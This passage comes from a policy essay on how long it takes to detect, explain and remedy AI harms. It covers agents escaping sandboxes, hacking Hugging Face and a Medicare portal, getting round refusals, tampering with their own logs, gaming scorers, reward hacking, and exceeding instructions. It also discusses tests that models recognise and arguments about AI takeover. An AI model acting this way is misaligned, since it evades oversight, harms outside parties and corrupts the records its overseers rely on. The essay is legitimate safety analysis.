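The harm was also small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Services Australia marked the incident as low in impact even after confirming it, and its security chief had not yet told Australia's AI Safety Institute when a minister's office asked about it on 19 September. This is a problem for premise 1 (present failures do less harm), because a failure that does little harm may also get little attention. The institute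 was interested in the case because an agent had met repeated refusals and found a way round them, not because of the statistics portal.

Anthropic's case shows that detection can be fast once somebody looks. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had also reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic notified the organisations concerned on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

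In one of these incidents, a Claude model published harmful code on a public software site. The site's own security systems removed it after about an hour, which didn't require anyone to know that an AI had published it. That is a very short lag, but 15 computers had already run the code.

Google's incidents came from the same set of tests, which an outside firm called Irregular ran for several developers. Google's model, Gemini, got into three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular did not know of the fault in its tests until Anthropic's review uncovered it. Irregular then told the other affected developers within days, in late July.

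The public did not learn of the incidents until 18 September, when Google confirmed them after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped by itself each time. Google did make sure that the three companies knew, so they could protect themselves. But a case in which a model stops is also useful evidence, particularly as one of Anthropic's models had continued after recognising that its target was real. Legislators and outside researchers could not compare the two until September. Incident-reporting duties aim to shorten the delay between a developer learning something and others hearing of it.

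### Explaining a failure and preventing the next one

The explanation for the Hugging Face attack changed within weeks. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may be impossible to solve. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, concluded in a 91-page analysis that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as legitimate. They had also tampered with records of their own actions.

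That correction took 36 days and required some 1,300 agent transcripts, which OpenAI supplied along with the agents' written reasoning. The correction affects the choice of remedy. If agents are trying to get the answers to a test, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer. If they are trying to hide how they got the answers, the developer must also protect the scoring and the records, and can trust the records less. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods, so stronger barriers alone would leave part of the cause in place. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

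By then OpenAI had changed its procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the changes on 18 August. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports in general terms that the company strengthened its research environments, had people attack them as a test, and extended its monitoring.

About a month later, on the weekend of 19–20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have been offline. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until somebody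 stopped it by hand. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September.

Since July the company had improved greatly in one respect, going from discovering an attack after 12 days to acknowledging an alert in minutes. It still had not prevented the same general kind of failure, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged the August upgrades insufficient. The September failure is an imperfect test of those upgrades, because OpenAI had said that they were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and the gap that the agent used may not have been like the earlier one. A developer can close every gap it knows about and still have a system that looks for others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, said the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or cover the problem up with a quick repair and resume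 training. The company had paused some training after each incident, which gave it time to do either.

Other cases from the same summer surfaced even later, on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US federal government websites. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rogue agents* reports that the agents do not appear to have exposed non-public information, but in one case they posted freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI was still reviewing these incidents when the September breakout happened. A company with a growing number of agents can therefore fall behind in explaining incidents even as it detects them faster.

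### Evidence about last year's models

Researchers can investigate an incident, but when a risk has not yet caused a known one, they have to produce the evidence themselves, and experiments on people are slow.

One such risk is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. Models score well on written biology tests, but that doesn't show that a novice with a model can do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, tested this in a randomized trial of 153 novices that ran from June to August 2025. The trial assigned about half of them to work with large language models and the others to rely on the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work needed to produce a virus.

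Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the full sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. The result is reassuring about what novices could achieve with those models in a few weeks, but too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit on individual tasks.

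The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Developers had released newer ones by the time it was published, and a repeat would presumably take about as long and have the same problem. Newer models should help novices more if the novices in the trial didn't know what to do next or couldn't tell why a step had failed, but better advice would help much less if they lacked practice at delicate physical work. The trial provides a baseline for later experiments and a reason not to infer practical ability from written tests, but it isn't evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe in this respect.

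People who summarise research face a similar delay. Bengio and colleagues published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They issued two shorter updates in between because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards. Updates like these get findings to governments sooner, but they can't speed up the underlying experiments.

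### Jobs and the problem of attribution

Researchers can sometimes detect a change fairly quickly and still disagree about its cause. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. The most exposed occupations are those in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. In an August 2026 update, the economists reported that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement in the workforce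 as a whole.

The timing fits AI, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it also fits several other explanations, including remote work. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers who sat close to their teammates received more comments on their code, and that the effect was largest for less experienced engineers. If remote work makes beginners harder to train, firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Most work that people can do from home is screen work, which is also the work most exposed to AI.

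Both explanations imply that employment falls first among young workers, that experienced workers in the same occupations keep their jobs, and that the change is concentrated in office occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as a fall in demand. But remote work affects some occupations in a firm more than others, so this comparison can't remove its effect. They therefore also looked separately at occupations that are hard to do from home, and found a similar pattern.

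That is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. Remote work could still be part of it, because few jobs are both highly exposed to AI and impossible to do remotely, and those few may be unusual in other ways. The timing also counts against remote work, which became common in 2020, well before the decline began. The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could plausibly have hidden the effect, but that is hard to test.

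The first payroll study came out 33 months after ChatGPT was released, and a year later economists were still arguing about the cause. So governments that want to help young workers don't know which remedy to choose. If remote work is responsible, firms could bring beginners and their mentors back to the office. That would do little for a beginner whose tasks a model now performs.

### From proposal to enforcement

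Laws take longer than most other remedies. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission could not fine developers for breaching those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

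The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

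The amendment took only eight months. It also added a ban on using AI to create sexual images of children or intimate images of people, which applies from December 2026. EU lawmakers can evidently act within about a year when the measure is narrow and they agree on it. The original Act took longer mostly because it was broad and because standards and agencies had to be in place before anyone could apply it.

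One advantage of the slow start was that legislators were able to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed. The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for these models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while negotiations were still going on. If legislators had finished in a year, they would have had to revise the new law almost immediately. This suggests that designing laws so they can be updated may matter as much as passing them quickly.

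### Dividing the lag by the doubling time

The table groups the intervals by stage. The start of each interval matters as much as its length, and lags from different rows should not simply be added.

| Stage | Case | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | GPT-4o update | First release, 24 April 2025 | OpenAI recognises the fault, 27 April | 3 days |
| Detection | Hugging Face | Main attack begins, 8 July 2026 | OpenAI finds its agents responsible, 20 July | 12 days |
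| Detection | Medicare portal | Agent gets in, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI has a record, by 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| Detection | Google | Incidents, May 2026 | Irregular tells developers, late July | 8 to 13 weeks |
| Detection | Anthropic | Earliest incident, April 2026 | Review finds it, by 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Detection | OpenAI recurrence | Alert, 19–20 September 2026 | Reviewer acknowledges it | Under 3 minutes |
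| Disclosure | Hugging Face | OpenAI finds its agents responsible, 20 July 2026 | Public statement, 21 July | 1 day |
| Disclosure | OpenAI recurrence | Alert, 19–20 September 2026 | Public statement, 25 September | 5 to 6 days |
| Disclosure | Anthropic | Review finds the incidents, 24 July 2026 | Public statement, 30 July | 6 days |
| Disclosure | Medicare portal | OpenAI has a record, by 12 August 2026 | Email to the agency, 10 September | At least 29 days |
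| Disclosure | Google | Irregular tells developers, late July 2026 | Public confirmation, 18 September | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Explanation | Hugging Face | OpenAI's first account, 21 July 2026 | METR and Redwood analysis, 26 August | 36 days |
| Explanation | Novice biology trial | Trial begins, June 2025 | Publication, February 2026 | 8 months |
| Explanation | Young workers' jobs | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Cause still in dispute, August 2026 | 45 months so far |
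| Remedy | GPT-4o update | OpenAI recognises the fault, 27 April 2025 | Previous version restored, 29 April | 2 days |
| Remedy | Medicare portal | Email to the agency, 10 September 2026 | Portal offline, 15 September | 5 days |
| Remedy | Hugging Face | OpenAI finds its agents responsible, 20 July 2026 | New safeguards announced, 18 August | 29 days |
| Remedy | EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months |
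| Remedy | EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | High-risk duties apply, December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |

Dividing these lags by the doubling time of AI capability gives the number of doublings that pass during each lag. If a law takes 36 months from proposal to effect, and the time horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, the horizon doubles nine times before the law applies, growing by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. If the Medicare portal's 89 days are typical for a security incident, about three quarters of a doubling passes, and the horizon grows by roughly two thirds. In the five days of the GPT-4o episode, it grows by about 3 per cent.

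The factor of 512 is a rough estimate because it depends on the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, about five doublings happen in the three years the law takes, and the factor is roughly 35. If it is 3.6 months, the most recent estimate, ten doublings happen and the factor is 1,024. The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant for three years, and few forecasters would commit to that.

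The ratio also doesn't measure how much of a remedy remains useful. A rule that lists the dangerous abilities of today's models may be useless after nine doublings, while a duty to keep records of what agents do could become more useful, because agents will be doing more. Many loops run at the same time, whereas the ratio is calculated as if each began only after the last had ended. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, companies were withdrawing faulty updates and repairing their test environments.

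The lag may also change as AI improves. Hugging Face's security team used AI models to reconstruct the July attack, and developers can use them to search more records than a human team could read. If detection speeds up as fast as the models improve, about the same number of doublings may pass before a harm is discovered. Better models would do much less to help a legislature reach agreement sooner, and an experiment in which people learn laboratory skills can't run faster than people learn.

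### Sudden harms and slow ones

A sudden harm is usually easier to notice than a gradual one. Hugging Face knew within days that somebody had broken in. A quick response protects the next target but not the first, which may be the one that matters if the harm is severe and irreversible. For such harms, response time should be measured from the earlier, harmless signs. In the Hugging Face case, the most valuable time to act was probably between late May and 8 July, when OpenAI had seen the behaviour but it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

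Slow harms leave plenty of time to act, but people have little reason to act because the cause is hard to identify in any one case. A graduate who doesn't get a first job can't tell whether AI was the cause, and neither can an employer who never advertised the post. The harm shows up only in a comparison of many people over several years, and by then many more people may have been exposed. If a harm takes two years to appear and the number of users doubles every year, the product will have four times as many users when the first cases emerge as it had when the people affected started using it, even if the product never improves.

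The GPT-4o update could have caused both obvious and gradual harm. Its flattery was blatant enough for users to notice within a weekend. OpenAI also mentioned concerns about emotional over-reliance, which milder flattery might encourage over many months without anyone complaining. People may rate such a model highly the whole time, so the user feedback that exposed the April update would give no warning.

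Slow harms are harder to study when models change often. Lead in petrol was the same substance for decades, so researchers could compare people who had breathed more of it with people who had breathed less. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for five years will have talked to many models, each with its own personality and faults. If such users are worse off than people who didn't use chatbots, a study may show that the habit did harm without showing which models were responsible or whether the current one is harmful.

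## Whether lessons from today's systems hold for stronger ones

A finding about last year's models helps with this year's only if both sets of models fail in similar ways. This is the unstated assumption behind premise 1 (present failures do less harm). If it is false, detecting problems and passing laws faster would help very little, because people would be learning about problems that newer systems no longer have.

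### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in a single leap, from systems that solved toy problems to one that could change the world. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explains that, if so, developers would learn little from ordinary experience before the leap, and could only practise by treating each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI gives this as the reason it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model.

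The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and each release also gives society time to adapt. Public release would therefore improve safety, though it looks reckless to someone who expects a sudden leap in capability.

The argument that lessons carry over to stronger systems assumes that successive systems have similar abilities and that systems with similar abilities fail in similar ways. The fairly steady growth of time horizons supports the first assumption, but capability charts can't establish the second. OpenAI doesn't quite claim the second either, since it describes lessons from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive". It also says it may limit risky models to trusted users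 or controlled settings. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. An essay on OpenAI's website goes further, calling for "extreme caution" and giving its author's personal view that broader interventions are needed beyond the company's own efforts.

Even if AI progress is continuous, society isn't guaranteed time to learn from early systems. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, however steep that trend is. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to leave it more different from today's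 world than today's is from that of the 1500s. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes a comparison with Mount Everest, where every spot is barely higher than the one beside it but nobody would want to ski down. The essay is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. By comparison, the EU took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to having enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

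Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that releasing models is helpful at present. But he expects existing safeguards to stop working for some new models, quite possibly just as failures become more dangerous, and he thinks iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, doubted that the company was set up to stop. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that OpenAI's account favours release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he also disputed the company's history, because he thought the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment. If so, a developer can learn from use while being cautious, without first deciding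 whether progress is continuous.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think the most important lesson can only come too late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, "Before", AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, "After", it could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains why they think tests in the first period cannot establish how AI will behave in the second.

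Developers have to align an AI before it is able to take over, and the alignment has to hold once it is able to. An AI that could not take over doesn't see takeover as a real option, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it had that option. Developers might trick a weak AI into believing it could take over, but an AI they can fool with imaginary weapons is different from one that understands its weapons because it built them. They might instead try to read the AI's internal states and predict its choices. That requires a theory of how its mind works, and the theory would face its first full test once the AI was able to take over. If the AI designs smarter successors, the theory has to hold for their minds too.

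Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for everything people could test but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, and a regulator who refused permission for the flight on those grounds would have seemed absurd. The analogy is fair to experimenters, since it leaves room for them to learn a great deal and perhaps get some warning. It also shows that people may take a long time to understand a warning, since astronomers knew about the discrepancy for more than half a century before Einstein explained it.

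In the earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objected that AI developers will get one attempt at the case that matters, which he calls the first critical try. He did not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human science if it had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having to be right the first time isn't frightening in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that people don't worry about it. People also sometimes succeed at something complex on the first attempt, as they did with the moon landing, because they have practised in safer conditions that are similar enough. The case for worrying about AI therefore depends on a further claim, that no safe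 conditions are similar enough. One possible reason, which Carlsmith considers particularly important, is that AIs might actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives.

Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a first critical try, the point when some AI first gains the ability to disempower all humans if it chooses to. If power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving, perhaps no single AI will ever gain that ability. He considers it harder to stop a group of AIs from gaining it together, because the defence against one powerful AI will probably consist partly of other AIs. Several AIs could disempower humanity without coordinating if they all sought power at around the same time. If their attempts were more spread out, people would have a better chance of containing each one before the next. Society can therefore depend less on AI systems' motives,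 even if it can't fully test them.

### Gradual takeoff

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that they can still learn something about it beforehand. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might deceive its overseers before any AI is dangerous enough for the deception to matter.

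Christiano's view depends on how he expects "takeoff" to go, meaning the period in which AI advances from modest influence to overwhelming power. He expects a weaker version of a powerful AI to come first, because it should be easier to build and almost as useful, and to change the world a good deal before the powerful version exists. He defines a gradual takeoff by economic output. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a gradual takeoff would mean growth far faster than normal.

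If Christiano is right, developers don't have to apply a method that works on weak systems directly to overwhelmingly strong ones. They can keep training as the systems become more intelligent and adjust the method at each step. Weaker AIs can also help with alignment research by proposing ideas and finding problems in them. Christiano adds that training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out AIs that hide their abilities and lie in wait. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will hide their abilities, but not that they will hide their motives, because an AI could do impressive work throughout training and still conceal what it would do with more power.

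Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also expects the world to become unrecognisable within years at most, and possibly months, of AI having a large impact, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. So his reply is only that useful lessons will exist, not that people will learn them. Four years is enough for a developer to find and correct many faults like the flattery in GPT-4o, but not enough for one law on the scale of the EU AI Act.

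### Promoting Bob

Both sides have used the same thought experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can throw him out, so his conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an AI safety researcher changes the story to fit continuous progress. In this version, employers promote many generations of Bobs in stages, from intern to junior worker to manager of other Bobs, then perhaps to mayor and provincial governor. A catastrophe without warning would require every Bob to hide his intentions perfectly at every stage, even though the Bobs do everything else imperfectly. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely and expects to see increasingly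 large failures along the way. If humanity still failed, it would have missed many chances to correct course.

To compare the two versions, suppose that some Bobs want power but try to seize it only when they think their chance of success is above a certain threshold. A Bob with a threshold of 10 per cent might try as mayor and would probably fail, which would warn everyone. A Bob with a threshold of 95 per cent behaves impeccably until he is almost sure to win. If Bob's employers promote him straight from the office to the palace, they get no warning from either kind of Bob. If they promote him in stages, they get a warning only if his threshold is low.

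How the employers respond to the warning also matters. If they fire every Bob they catch and promote the rest, they end up with a mix of honest and patient Bobs they can't tell apart. They may do better to find out why some Bobs want to seize power and change how they train all of them, because that could remove the motive from the patient ones too. Learning this way is harder than blocking each new trick, and its success is harder to check.

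An AI model could quite plausibly be impatient, because its developer may replace it within months. A model that expects a successor with different aims has a reason to act early, even with poor odds of success. A commenter on the non-review asked what would happen if all such models were allies, each content for a later one to take over. They could then wait through many generations of models.

Another difficulty raised there depends on which of two capability levels AIs reach first. Above level X, an AI with hostile aims can hide them reliably, and at level Y such AIs can take over. If Y is well above X, the only hostile AIs researchers can study are those below X, which may be unrepresentative because they are bad at hiding. If Y were eight times X on a measure that doubles every four months, researchers could not reliably detect hostile aims during the year before takeover became possible.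 If X is above Y, failures remain visible until takeover becomes possible. Nobody knows which level is lower, and the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky depends largely on this.

The thought experiment counters the strongest version of the pessimistic view by showing that gradual promotion can teach something, but it doesn't show that the last promotion is like the others. A reply to the non-review argued that even when the move between two conditions is smooth, a lesson from one still has to hold in the other. Someone else answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions matters only if it affects how the machine works. Bob's new army matters because the story assumes he may have ambitions of his own. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that AIs with very broad powers would face conditions far outside their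 training, but considers it at least plausible that they would keep following instructions.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a new model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use within the company, and during that time the model took unwanted actions that the tests for earlier models had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes went beyond the limits OpenAI had set.

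In one case, the model was told to report some results only in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. It also posted them on a public website, because that was the rule for participants in the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the disclosure. Several participants had already used the method, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later built on it during an outside evaluation. The disclosure seems to have done no damage.

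OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and gave users a clearer view of its actions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look acceptable even when the result is not. Then it replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention.

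This episode is good evidence for part of the case for iterative deployment. Real use revealed failures that the tests had missed, limited access kept the consequences small, and OpenAI says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But the public had no access to this model, so the episode supports careful use by a few people and is little evidence of whether general release would have taught OpenAI more.

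OpenAI's finding also counts against relying on tests designed for earlier models and, to some extent, against trying to make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Earlier models gave up, so no amount of experience with them would have shown what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI learned this only from the new model, and a good result on the old tests would have been falsely reassuring.

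OpenAI was reporting on itself and did not say how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught. The replays were few, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same action the second time. The replayed incidents were also ones OpenAI had studied when designing the safeguards, so they were probably easier to catch than a new kind of failure. On the day the account appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and another breakout followed in September. These cases may not have involved the safeguards it had described, but they are a reason not to conclude much from several quiet weeks.

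### Tests that models recognise

Pre-release tests could also fail because a model notices that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is an early, weaker form of the problem with Bob, who knows that the town is only a trial.

Current models have some ability to tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that when frontier models were asked whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, they did better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. In all six, it could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier may be responding to differences in style, and the result shows only that the model contains information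 that distinguishes the two kinds of prompts, not that it acts on that information.

A third approach is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied an experimental OpenAI training run in which this rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The result shows that the rate can change a lot during training, but a single run isn't enough to tell how common such a rise is.

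The more tests a model recognises, the more the results could be distorted. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it believes a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *d* of the tests, testers will observe a rate of (1 − *d*)*r*. When *d* is 2 per cent, the observed rate is close to the true one. At 20.6 per cent, it is about four fifths of the true rate, which is a tolerable error. At 99 per cent, it is only a hundredth of the true rate, and testers could easily conclude that the model is safe.

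The true value of *d* may be higher than the count suggests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested, both in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). This suggests that most of the tests were not obviously artificial, but the report warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

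Models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but not always. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, and another in which mentioning a test had limited effect on behaviour. The experiments differ in what they measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

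The error can also be in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is assessing it, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer who sees bad behaviour in a test may therefore be overestimating the danger.

More realistic tests help to some extent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But this method works only for situations that have already arisen in use. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it tests for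 arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model with this information could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are. Testing before release is therefore weakest for the failures that would do the most harm, which supports premise 4 (testing can't replace real use). This doesn't mean developers should give models those tasks to see how they behave.

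### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about frequent small errors should carry over best. Williams and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence. They predicted how often new OpenAI models would misbehave, then checked after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. Across 60 comparisons, the predictions were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests made up of especially difficult prompts.

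A much cruder method, assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, also did well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers could not show that their simulation was more accurate overall than this assumption. The cruder method's success is encouraging for learning from use, because it means that many everyday faults stay about as common from one release to the next.

The researchers' worst forecast was for calculator hacking, their name for a fault in which a model earns reward in training by unintended means. They predicted that it would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to imperfect copies of the tools and settings that the model has in real use, and estimate that with perfect copies the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But these models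 were closely related, and OpenAI released them within months of each other. If each new model added a twofold error in the same direction, a forecast five models ahead would be off by a factor of 32. Very rare failures may not appear at all. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1.3 million.

Developers can learn least from today's systems about failures that appear only above some level of capability, because below that level there is nothing to observe. The persistence of OpenAI's long-running model is a mild example, and a successful bid for power would be an extreme one. Experience can still suggest where to look. A developer that has seen a persistent model get past its limits can test the next one for longer and watch it more closely. Researchers can also deliberately produce a failure in a small model,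 as Christiano proposes. Treating the absence of a failure as a lesson is dangerous. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz thinks people were wrong to conclude that the caution over its release had been silly. Nobody knew at the time what the model would make possible, and releasing it gradually was a way to find out while OpenAI could still withdraw it.

Success in reducing visible failures is similarly hard to interpret. One commenter on the non-review wanted developers to bring failures close to zero in tasks that current models can already handle before building stronger models. If methods don't work in easy cases, there is little reason to trust them in hard ones. Another commenter worried that developers would then treat any falling failure rate as progress. The rate can fall because the model has improved, because it has learned to recognise the test, or because the remaining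 failures are ones the monitoring cannot detect.

Institutional habits should carry over well, since most of them do not depend on how a particular model fails. A company that keeps full records can search them for a kind of failure that nobody had thought of when it made them. Because Anthropic had kept such records, it took about a day in July to find break-ins from April. A duty to report incidents and the practice of keeping an earlier version ready to restore also remain useful when the models change.

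Bad habits also carry over to stronger systems. Mowshowitz points out that if one company releases every model as soon as it is ready, others come to do the same. Staff who have seen many harmless alerts may let a test continue after the next one, as OpenAI's staff did in June before the attack on Hugging Face. After ten years of releases without a disaster, a company could be very reluctant to stop, even if it has kept excellent records.

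## Economic models of learning about harm during adoption

Even if lessons carry over from one system to the next, society has to decide how widely to use AI while still learning about its harms. Economists have modelled this choice as one made by a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best expected result for society. The planner has a technology that is useful but may prove harmful. Three such models lead to very different advice, from adopting over several decades to adopting at once. The models differ mainly in how the planner learns about the harm and how much the planner can undo.

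### When time alone reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power. For example, disinformation does more harm when the AI that produces it writes better. Some sectors can then return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one. Schools, for instance, may be unable to give up chatbots even if it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

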